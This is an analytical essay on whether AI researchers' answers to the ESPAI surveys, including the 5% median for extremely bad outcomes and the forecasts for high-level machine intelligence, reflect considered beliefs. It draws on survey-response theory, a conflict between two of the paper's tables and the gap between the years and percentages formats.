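# Whether AI researchers' survey answers reflect considered beliefs

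## What the surveys ask and what counts as a considered belief

Research groups have surveyed artificial intelligence (AI) experts about the future of their field since at least 2009. The questions cover when machines will be able to do all the work people do and what the consequences might be, including human extinction. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, first ran the widely quoted Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

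Respondents to the 2023 wave had to suppose that machines will one day outdo human workers at every task, and then divide 100 percentage points among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much-quoted median of 5% for the worst of the five. The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022.

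Some people read the 5% figure as a forecast by researchers who know the technology and have considered the danger. Others read it as an offhand guess by people who had never thought about the question and entered a small number because they had to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, takes a position between the two. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote, treats the answers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Grace still considers them informative because they refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. If the 5% is a considered belief, it should stay roughly the same when the question is reworded or respondents think for another ten minutes, but there is no reason to expect that of a guess.

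### How the survey works

ESPAI surveys published authors rather than hand-picked authorities. For the 2022 wave, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them replied (17%). For 2023, it wrote to every author from six venues whose address it could find. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied (15%). The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that strong opinions about risk would have little effect on who chose to take part. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher than in 2023. In late 2025, AI Impacts still described the 2024 results as coming soon.

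AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each in 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first offered the money to a random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another group of the same size, then extended the offer to everybody because of the difference in response rates. The payment did not depend on how long respondents thought about their answers or whether their forecasts turned out to be right. AI Impacts estimates that the whole survey takes about 15 minutes. In that time a respondent might give three numbers for each of four narrow tasks, three for the arrival of human-level machines and five for its consequences, or twenty in total, not counting the separate questions on extinction or safety research.

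Almost no respondent sees every question. Many questions have more than one version, and the team randomly assigns respondents to one of them. The groups are therefore alike on average, so a large gap between their answers suggests that the wording made the difference.

Most interest in the forecast dates centers on two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is achieved when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents are told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The HLMI question also assumes that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question follows questions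 about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which occupation might be among the last to be automated. The 2023 analysis covered 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, one would expect HLMI to bring about FAOL, or come close to it.

AI Impacts asks for dates in two formats. Fixed-probabilities questions list 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent fills in the number of years until the milestone is that likely. Fixed-years questions list horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and the respondent fills in the probabilities. (For HLMI the last horizon is 40 years because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the team kept for comparison.) Someone who gives HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20" next to 50% in one format and "50%" next to 20 years in the other. Each respondent gets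 the same format throughout, and fixed-years questions produce systematically later dates.

The headline figure of 5% for extremely bad outcomes is a median, which means that at least half the respondents wrote 5% or more and at least half wrote 5% or less. Their answers varied, with 38% giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance and about 42% giving them less than 5%. The medians for the five outcomes, from best to worst, are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These add up to 75%, so they can't be read as one person's probabilities, which had to add up to 100%. The means (23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%) do add up to 100%. The mean for the worst outcome is higher than the median because a minority with very high numbers can pull a mean upward, whereas the median would stay at 5% even if everybody above it doubled their answer.

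The published years for HLMI and FAOL come from a different procedure. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability. They then average the curves and report the year at which the average reaches 50%. This is the t that solves (1/n) Σ F_i(t) = 0.5, where n is the number of respondents and F_i(t) is the fitted probability for respondent i that the milestone arrives by year t. The average may not match any respondent's view. The fitting also produces the same kind of smooth curve whether a respondent typed the three numbers in haste or took them from a careful model.

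### Where survey answers come from

In *Background Papers* (Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, 1984), the psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided answering a survey question into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, making a judgment and selecting a response. Each step can go wrong, even when the question is whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. People may differ over which days count, merge two similar visits in memory, misjudge whether a half-remembered visit falls inside the period, or leave something out to avoid embarrassment. They also take shortcuts, and some settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking.

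A question about extinction is hard at all four steps. The respondent has to decide what counts as "extremely bad", recall the relevant arguments, judge how confident they make him or her, and express that confidence as a percentage. AI Impacts checked for comprehension problems by having test respondents talk aloud as they answered, but it concedes that it is not entirely clear which catastrophes people have in mind. Schaeffer and Presser, reviewing models of the process, describe what follows comprehension as "retrieving or constructing an answer". The dispute over ESPAI is largely about whether respondents retrieve an answer they already had or construct one when asked.

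Survey respondents sometimes have no belief to retrieve. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Converse (1964) drew on a study in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, where coin-tossing would have given ten. People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If opinions had been drifting, the second interview should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that the pattern fitted a population in which a hard core had perfectly stable opinions and everyone else's answers were statistically random.

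If a share s of people keep the same opinion and the rest choose a side at random with equal probability, the proportion on the same side in any two interviews is s + (1 − s)/2, however far apart the interviews are. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3. Taken at face value, this means about 30% of the public had an opinion on a typical question, and the other 70% gave non-attitudes, which are answers given without a prior view. The model fitted almost perfectly for one abstract question, on the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had really changed their minds.

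AI researchers are not a cross-section of voters, and Converse expected far more stable opinions from political elites. He thought about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would give stable answers, though he inferred this from roll-call votes rather than repeat interviews. But he also found that different controversies engage different people, so someone with firm views on one subject may have none on another. An expert in training neural networks may therefore have no opinion on the automation of surgery, let alone on human survival.

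Other political scientists, among them Christopher Achen, replied that people do have stable attitudes and that their answers vary because the questions are vague. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. On their theory, most people hold considerations, or reasons, on both sides of an issue. A question brings a sample of these to mind, recently used ones being more likely to come up, and the respondent averages over the sample. In May, one of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because education was in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention the crisis. The teacher had opinions both times, but different ones had come to mind.

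When interviewers asked people just after an answer what they had been thinking, between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, the share rose to roughly 75%. These figures rest on coders' readings of rough transcripts, and coders differed in 10% to 15% of cases. Thinking revealed conflict that quick answers had hidden. The theory also implies that thinking should make answers more stable. Someone who has thought a lot about an issue has more considerations to average over, while someone who rarely thinks about it may answer from whichever one comes to mind. An average of k independent draws has 1/k the variance of a single draw.

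The way a question is asked can also shape the judgment. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form beliefs and preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already had. Its main example is the preference reversal. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers one bet with 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24, and another with 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had earlier chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price focus on the sums at stake because a price is itself an amount of money, while people choosing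 between bets give more weight to the odds. Answering in years instead of percentages might similarly change what survey respondents focus on.

Economists tried to eliminate the reversals by raising the stakes and mostly failed. Two teams succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which ESPAI respondents face. The analogy is limited because the correct price of a bet depends on what it is worth to the gambler, while the date HLMI arrives, if it ever does, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. A constructed answer can also be a good one, since a researcher who has never wondered when machines will perform surgery may still work out a sensible date on the spot from what they know about robotics.

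For these reasons, "considered" has to be a matter of degree. A considered belief is a view that someone held before being asked, or reached by real reflection on the question, and that stays stable under rewording and further thought. People can meet each of these conditions more or less fully, and can meet them for one claim but not for a related one. For example, a researcher may have been convinced for years that advanced AI is dangerous without having a settled view on whether the chance of catastrophe is 3% or 15%. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, note that Converse came to treat the "crystallization" of an attitude as continuous. They objected, more sharply in 1992, that nobody had found a way to measure crystallization apart from the stability it was supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this circularity by using several kinds of evidence.

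### Tests of a considered belief

Prior thought about the subject is the most direct evidence of a considered belief. ESPAI includes a question on how much respondents have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and someone who cannot remember ever doing so had no belief about them before taking the survey. The responses reveal little about the quality of the thinking, because a person may have read about AI risk for years and still make up a number on the spot.

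A considered belief should also stay the same when a question's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. ESPAI randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, which allows a between-subjects comparison. The effects of wording and order can be very large. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recount, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% would do so if the interviewer had first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. However, wording and order also affect well-informed people, so a gap between groups does not prove that respondents had no view beforehand, nor does it show which individuals the wording affected. Agreement between groups does not prove that respondents hold considered beliefs either, since a habit of writing 5% for any remote disaster would also produce it.

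Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability and logic. The chance of extinction within 100 years cannot exceed the chance of extinction at any time, and the chance that HLMI exists by 2050 cannot be lower than the chance that it exists by 2040. Converse gives a reason to connect coherence with thought. He cites an experiment by McGuire, who scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students without pointing out that they belonged together. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were measurably less inconsistent. Having the ideas in mind at about the same time seems to have been enough. In the 2023 ESPAI, 206 participants gave probabilities that fell as the years went by. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and dropped them, which is reasonable, but it means that the published curves leave out the most obvious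 incoherence. The test is also easy to pass without much thought, since anyone can type 10, 20 and 30 in ascending order.

Stability under reflection is harder to observe. Measuring it requires going back to the same people, as the voter study did, preferably after they have had time to think or have heard objections. ESPAI compares one wave with the next and does not track individuals, so evidence on this point has to come mostly from panels and forecasting tournaments. People can keep the same answer out of stubbornness, and changing it is not in itself a bad sign. A researcher who goes from 5% to 10% because of a new argument is being thoughtful, while one who makes the same move for no reason they could give looks more like Converse's coin-tossers.

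Whether a belief is considered is a separate question from whether it is accurate. People can think hard for years and still be wrong, and the average of many careless guesses can be close to the truth if their errors fall in different directions and cancel. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that they disagree too widely for many of them to be near the truth, but point out that averages of large, noisy sets of predictions are sometimes fairly accurate. A wording that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction also shifts the average, so Grace and colleagues count framing effects as evidence against the aggregate forecasts too. We may never learn how accurate the answers about extinction were, because humanity's survival would be compatible with a prior extinction risk of either 5% or 0.01%.

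## How much thought respondents say they have given the questions

Two ESPAI questions deal directly with prior thought. In one, respondents report how much they have thought about when HLMI "or something similar" will be developed. In the other, they report how much they have thought about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". AI Impacts gives the five possible answers to the second, each with an example:

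- Very little: "I can't remember thinking about this."
- A little: "It has come up in conversation a few times"
- A moderate amount: "I read something about it now and again"
- A lot: "I have thought enough to have my own views"
- A great deal: "This has been a particular interest of mine"

In 2023, 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal" for social impacts and 7.6% chose it for the timing of HLMI. Grace and colleagues cite these low shares as evidence that the survey did not mainly attract people for whom the future of AI is an ideological issue. The shares also mean that few respondents had specialised in either subject. But "a great deal" is a demanding answer, and people who choose "a lot" already say they have their own views, which is close to what a considered belief requires.

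The paper does not print the shares for the other answers, but an appendix table lists 621 people in the bottom two categories for social impacts and 1,113 in the top two. Those are about 23% and 41% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about HLMI's long-run impact. The remaining 36% chose "a moderate amount" or gave no answer. On these figures, roughly three in ten respondents chose "a lot". The group sizes are uncertain because the percentages printed beside them conflict with the rest of the paper.

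Someone with no prior view could form a considered one while taking the survey, but they would have little time to do it. Grace and colleagues estimate a median completion time of 16 minutes. A respondent might have to give twenty numbers in that time, which leaves less than 48 seconds for each because they also have to read the definitions and answer the multiple-choice questions. Some people presumably took much longer.

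A lack of prior thought rarely stopped people from answering. They could skip every question except the one about HLMI's long-run impact, yet 95% of them answered a question on extinction. The headline 5% comes from the required question, where even people who could not remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines had to divide 100 points among five futures to continue.

### Answers by amount of thought

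Grace and colleagues report these median probabilities for people who had thought less and people who had thought more:

| Outcome | Thought less | Thought more |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 15% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment (separate questions) | 5% | 9% |

For the extinction questions, the "less" group is respondents who chose one of the two lowest answers about prior thought, and the "more" group is those who chose one of the two highest. On the long-run impact question, the two groups had the same median for the worst outcome, but those who had thought more had a higher median for the best one. People who had thought more gave a higher figure for disaster only when the question was specifically about extinction.

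A small number of people could produce the gap between medians of 5% and 9%, even though one is nearly twice the other. Across the three versions of the extinction question, about 47% of all respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and the overall median was 5%. For a group's median to be 9%, about half its members must answer 9% or more. If hardly anyone picks a number between 9% and 10%, that group needs only about 50% of its members to answer 10% or more, compared with 47% of all respondents. The real difference between the groups may be larger, but it can't be determined from the medians, and Grace and colleagues report no significance test or margin of error for the comparison.

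The paper breaks down HLMI forecasts by the region where respondents studied, their years in the field and their citations, but not by how much they had thought about timing. It is therefore unclear whether the 7.6% with a particular interest in the question expect HLMI earlier or later than other respondents.

### A conflict between two tables

Thought appears to matter far more in the appendix table with the group sizes. There, 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought "a little" or "very little". The order is reversed for extremely good outcomes, which 41% of the high-thought group and 68% of the low-thought group gave a probability above 10%.

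Of these four percentages, only the 34% is compatible with the reported medians. If 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median must be above 10%, but the reported median is 5%. If only 41% of the high-thought group gave extremely good outcomes more than 10%, that group's median can't be 15%. And if 68% of the low-thought group gave them more than 10%, its median can't be 10%.

The two tables might divide respondents differently, since the table of medians labels its groups only as having thought more or less. But the 71% also fails a check that does not involve the medians. Of the 2,704 people who answered the long-run impact question, 38%, or about 1,027, gave the worst outcome at least 10%. If the table is right, about 790 of them were in the high-thought group and 211 in the low-thought group. That leaves 26 of the remaining 970 respondents, or about 3%. Most of those 970 had presumably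 thought a moderate amount, so their share should probably be between 34% and 71%. The remainder would be even smaller if the 38% excluded people who answered exactly 10%, as the table does.

Swapping the column headings would reconcile the figures for extremely good outcomes but not for extremely bad ones. It would mean that 71% of the low-thought group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, yet that group's median is 5%. If the figures came from the extinction questions by mistake, that would not explain the discrepancy either, because the high-thought group's median there was 9%.

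The conflicting figures in the two tables appear in both the January 2024 preprint and the October 2025 journal version. AI Impacts has published the anonymized responses, so a recount could show which figures are wrong. Until then, the 71% is not reliable evidence that thinking about AI makes researchers pessimistic.

Some of the team's own reasoning depends on this table. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues cited it to suggest that respondents would be unlikely to give radically lower numbers after seeing more examples of risks, and the journal version keeps a form of this argument. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts cites the same part of the appendix for the statement that people who have thought more give "similar and somewhat higher numbers". The medians fit that description. They support the claim that people who have thought more do not give lower numbers, but not the claim that they give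 much higher ones.

### Learning, selection and common opinion

Thinking about AI might raise people's estimates, because a researcher who works through an argument for the danger may notice a problem they had missed. But if this were the main reason for the gap, the median for extremely bad outcomes on the long-run impact question would probably be higher too, and it isn't.

Years in the field provide another rough check, because people who have worked in it longer have had more time to think about the questions. Among respondents with at least five years in their current field, 54% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more. The share was 51% among those with at least ten years and 48% among those with at least twenty. This is weak evidence against the idea that people revise their answers as they gain experience, since veterans differ from newcomers in other ways and may not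 have spent the extra years thinking about these questions.

Alternatively, people who are already worried may think about the subject more. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility and say it is unclear how to interpret the association. Even if thinking never changed anyone's mind, the 9% median would still appear if people with estimates of 10% or more were about 10% to 15% more likely than others to have thought a lot about the subject. Learning could also produce the gap if it raised the estimates of just a few people in every hundred from below 10% to 10% or more.

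Hope as well as worry may draw researchers to the subject, since someone who expects AI to be either wonderful or catastrophic has more reason to think about its impact than someone who expects it to resemble earlier software. This would help explain why the median estimate for extremely good outcomes was also higher among people who had thought more, which selection by worry alone would not predict. Selection in this broader sense therefore seems a slightly better explanation than learning, but the question is far from settled because the survey measured thought and estimates at the same time. Distinguishing selection from learning would require giving randomly chosen people new material to think about and comparing their answers with other people's.

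Critics of ESPAI suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part, which would inflate the results. In reply, AI Impacts points to the respondents who had thought about social impacts "a little" or "very little". Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, and a topic they had barely considered is unlikely to have persuaded them to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it weakens the case that the 5% is the product of reflection, because respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median.

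Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject may have got their 5% by echoing the common view in their field. They had plenty to echo by October 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, two open letters about AI safety had received wide publicity, and the invitation emails linked to past ESPAI surveys. But respondents in 2016 also gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%, before there was any ESPAI result to repeat. They could still have absorbed a general level of concern from colleagues and turned it into a number when asked.

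Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". So most thought they disagreed at least moderately, which is weak evidence that they are not just echoing other researchers. But they may be wrong about their independence, and someone with their own view on timing may still borrow one on extinction.

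### Limits of self-reports and think-aloud tests

"Very little" is the most informative answer about prior thought, because respondents who chose it almost certainly formed any probability of extinction they gave while taking the survey. "A lot" is harder to interpret. Researchers may not like to admit neglecting the consequences of their own field, and people differ in how much thought they consider "enough". The five examples also mix different things, including conversation, reading, opinion and interest. A person who reads about AI risk every week without reaching a conclusion might choose "a moderate amount", while someone who made up their mind in one evening could truthfully choose "a lot".

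The question also covers much more than extinction, since the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines include unemployment, inequality and the spread of false information. A respondent who has studied the effect of automation on wages for ten years could honestly answer "a great deal" without ever having considered whether humanity will survive. Familiarity with particular ideas from AI safety would be a better measure of thought about extinction, but it would still not show how a respondent arrived at a percentage.

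Think-aloud tests give more direct evidence of how respondents reach their answers. According to AI Impacts, the team refined the new questions for 2023 over several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others, who explained how they understood the questions and how they were going about answering them. Such interviews are good for catching misreadings. Based partly on this testing, Grace and colleagues suggested in the preprint that some people might picture physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

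The interviews could in principle also show whether people recall a probability or make one up, since a test respondent might say "I've never thought about this, maybe 5%." But the published accounts describe the interviews as a way to improve the wording and do not report how often people said such things. The people interviewed may also have been unlike the published authors who later took the survey. Talking through an answer also makes people reflect, which can change what they say, as Zaller and Feldman's interviews showed. A graduate student explaining each number to an interviewer has probably thought harder about it than an author alone at a screen with less than a minute for each.

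## Dates and probabilities: the same forecast asked two ways

Self-reports of prior thought depend on respondents' memory and candour, but ESPAI's timing questions allow a test that doesn't. A random half of the respondents are given fixed probabilities and write a year for each (the "years group"), while the other half are given fixed years and write a percentage for each (the "percentages group").

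Someone with coherent beliefs would write 20 years or less next to 50% exactly when they would give HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The share of the years group who write 20 or less next to 50% should therefore match the share of the percentages group who write 50% or more next to 20 years. For the same reason, if the median date for an even chance is 20 years away, the median probability for 20 years should be about 50%. This holds even if respondents disagree with one another or are wrong. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the formats logically equivalent apart from the points they sample, but found that respondents to the 2016 survey did not treat them as equivalent.

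### The gap in the 2023 answers

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the unprocessed 2023 answers about HLMI:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
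| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The group asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. The group asked for percentages gave a median of 30% at 20 years, and its median did not reach 50% until 40 years. The dates for a 10% chance also differed by a factor of two, at 5 years for the first group and 10 for the second.

The same curve fits both groups' medians fairly well if its time scale is doubled for the percentages group. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of 1.5 that reaches 50% at 20 years reaches 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 53, close to the years group's medians. With the time scale doubled, the curve gives 10%, 24% and 50% at 10, 20 and 40 years. The percentages group's medians at those points were 10%, 30% and 50%.

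Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting a curve to each person's answers. The average probability reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among the 875 people in the years group, and after 34 years (2057) among the 837 in the percentages group. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

People in the same group disagreed by much more than a factor of two. In the group asked for years, the 85th percentile for the number of years until an even chance was about seven times the 15th. Unlike the format effect, these differences can partly cancel out in an average.

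The mismatch also appears in Adamczewski's analysis of the question about retail salespeople, a familiar job. At least 85% of the years group said the chance of automation would reach 50% within 20 years. In the percentages group, the median answer for 20 years was 50%, but a quarter of respondents answered 30% or less, so at most 75% can have given a chance of 50% or more. The percentages group's median for 50 years was 90%, yet at least 85% of the years group expected the chance to reach 90% sooner than that.

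### How often the gap appears

The effect appeared in the first survey, in 2016. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 40 years away, but the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30%. The team had already seen the effect in pilot tests on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, so it is not unique to AI researchers. In preliminary results from the 2022 survey, Grace (2022) gives fitted figures of 29 years for the group asked for years and 46 for the group asked for percentages. Both figures had fallen by 12 years when the survey ran again in 2023, which illustrates that a trend can remain visible despite a steady bias.

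The direction of the effect has been more stable than its size. A regression on the 2016 data implies that the years format shortened HLMI forecasts by about 29%, but the p-value is 0.04, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) estimated 57% from a separate 2019 survey that used a less demanding definition of human-level machines. The fitted figures imply 37% for 2022 and 50% for 2023.

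Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect overall. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. The researchers fitted a distribution to each person's answers and found no significant difference in median forecasts between people who gave years and people who gave percentages (p = 0.88). The raw answers still differed at high probabilities. AI researchers who gave years had a median of 2100 for a 90% chance, while those who gave percentages had a median of 70% for 2100. Among the public, the medians were 2075 for a 90% chance and 60% for 2100.

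AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also shows the two formats disagreeing at high probabilities. It lists medians in both formats for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. For 15 of the tasks, the group asked for years gave a median of 10 years for a 50% chance. The group asked for percentages gave a median chance at 10 years of exactly 50% on five of these tasks, higher on three and lower on seven, so the formats agree fairly well at even odds. For 14 tasks, the first group's median for a 90% chance was either 10 or 20 years, but on 13 of them the second group's median for the same horizon was between 40% and 79%. Only 24 to 52 people considered each task, so any single comparison is noisy, but chance is unlikely to explain 13 out of 14.

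For distant milestones, the two groups' answers differ even at probabilities well below 90%. Both groups put truck driving at 50% after 10 years. But for the occupation of AI researcher, the group asked for years gave a median of 50 years for a 50% chance, while the group asked for percentages gave a median of 10% at 50 years.

### Why the formats might give different answers

A reluctance to state high probabilities would explain much of the pattern in the narrow tasks. In the years format, AI Impacts supplies the "90%" and respondents only have to give a date. In the percentages format, respondents have to state a number like 90% themselves, and cautious people may stop at 70%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups' HLMI dates in 2023 differed by a factor of two even at 10%. Some people are also willing to express certainty, since more than a quarter of the percentages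 group gave retail salespeople a 100% chance of being automatable within 50 years.

Respondents may also have spread their answers across the scale. Someone who thinks machines will almost certainly be able to drive trucks within 10 years should write about 95% in the 10-year box, but that leaves little room for higher numbers in the 20-year and 50-year boxes. They might find it more natural to write 50%, 75% and 95%, which were the median answers for truck drivers in 2016 among those asked for percentages. However, the same habit should keep people from writing numbers close to zero in all three boxes for a distant milestone, and the medians for the job of AI researcher were 0%, 1% and 10%.

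An explanation based on anchoring to the dates, meaning that people start from an available number and adjust too little, has the same weakness. Horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years might lead people to place near events later, but they should also lead people to place distant events earlier, and the percentages group's forecasts put distant events later.

The supplied probabilities may matter more for events such as HLMI. Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely implies that it will become 90% likely at some point. Someone who doubts this can write a low number in the percentages format, but in the years format they have to type "never" or name a date. Very few typed "never". AI Impacts recorded such answers as 100 million years, and the mean answer in 2023 for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, which is what four "never" answers among 875 people would produce. Dreksler and colleagues did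 not let people in the years format answer "never", and suggest this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

Naming a date may also encourage people to imagine how a machine could come to do the job, while naming a probability may encourage them to think of what might go wrong. This would fit Slovic's account of preference reversals and could apply to both near and distant events, but ESPAI has no question that tests it. No single mechanism on this list easily explains all the results. The need to leave room on the scale seems more plausible for near tasks, and the implication that the event will happen seems more plausible for distant ones.

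### Which format deserves more trust

Specialists in probability judgment call the dates in the years format quantiles, meaning values that a quantity has a given chance of falling below. The date for a 90% chance is the 90% quantile. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which people did slightly but consistently better when asked for the probabilities of fixed values than when asked for quantiles. Their answers were more accurate and more precise, and they less often broke the rule that cumulative probabilities can't fall as the value rises. Most participants also preferred giving probabilities, which was a little faster.

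ESPAI's percentages format is closer to that method, so the experiment gives a weak reason to prefer 2057 to 2040. The method's advantage was slight, and participants made their judgments through a series of comparisons, some with a probability wheel, instead of typing three numbers into a form. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, and averaged over both. Zhang and colleagues asked for research on what causes the effect and which format is better calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen closer to 70% of the time.

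There is also some disagreement about how general the effect is. AI Impacts had not seen it elsewhere when it wrote *Chance date bias*, a short page on the subject, but the 2017 paper cites earlier forecasting studies that documented differences between the formats. Both can be true if the earlier differences took another form. It is unclear whether superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, would show the same gap. They have more practice at expressing uncertainty in numbers, but practice with one format might not carry over to the other.

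### From three numbers to one date

AI Impacts can combine the two formats only because it fits a gamma curve to each respondent's answers. The team chooses the curve's two parameters, shape and scale, to minimise Σ (p_j − G(t_j))², where p_j is the respondent's probability for year t_j and G(t_j) is the curve's value there. A curve with two parameters can pass through two points but generally not three, so it often misses at least one of the answers.

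Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses he examined. One person gave a 90% chance of the event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error counts this as a miss of only ten percentage points, although the curve's odds are 777 times the person's. Adamczewski recommends either a measure called log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, or a flexible curve that passes through all three points.

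These corrections barely change the aggregate forecast, and the fitting does not create the gap between formats. The mean answers in the percentages group were 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40 years. A straight line between them crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the fitted value of 34 years.

The curve matters more when it is extrapolated beyond the respondents' answers. Anyone who gives HLMI less than a 50% chance within 40 years has not named a date for an even chance, so that date has to be estimated from the curve. For FAOL, the percentages group's median was only 10% at 50 years, the longest horizon, so most of its dates for an even chance are extrapolations. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a gamma curve always approaches 100%, even if the respondent believes the event may never happen.

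Averaging the curves also requires choosing between the mean and the median. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0%, 10% and 80% by some year. The mean is 30%, but the median is 10%. If they give 40%, 95% and 100% for a later year, the mean is about 78% and the median is 95%. The person who expects the event soon pulls the mean above the median early on, and the one who remains doubtful pulls it below the median later. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. The published mean curve for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, and a median curve would be steeper.

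Choosing between means and medians affects the 50% date less than the question format does. With means, the two groups' forecasts reach 50% after 17 and 34 years, and with medians of the raw answers, after 20 and 40. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of each gamma parameter, which moved the 2016 forecast only from 2061 to 2058. Adamczewski prefers medians but has very low confidence that they are an improvement. His own headline date of 2073 is much later mainly because he gives equal weight to full automation of labor (FAOL), for which respondents give far later dates.

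Means of probabilities also give little weight to extreme answers. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. If the two probabilities are combined using the geometric mean of their odds, the same change lowers the result from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Using the geometric mean makes sense only if the person who wrote 0.1% meant something different from 1%. Deciding how to average the forecasts therefore requires a view on how carefully people chose their numbers.

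### Vague, missing or badly expressed beliefs

A twofold gap between the formats is hard to reconcile with precise beliefs about HLMI. If most researchers had settled on a date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, they would have given roughly the same date in either format. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of calling the spread of answers disagreement, but he still thinks combining the formats is necessary to get a useful result.

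However, the answers are not arbitrary. In 2016, when respondents were asked when each narrow task would have a 50% chance of being achieved, the three with the latest dates were proving publishable theorems, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition and writing a bestseller. When respondents were asked for probabilities instead, the same three tasks had the lowest chances of being achieved within 10 years. People who had no views and were reacting to the numbers on the form would not have agreed on the order. This is good evidence against non-attitudes about narrow tasks. It is weaker evidence for HLMI, because anyone can see from the definition that a machine able to do everything should come after one able to fold laundry.

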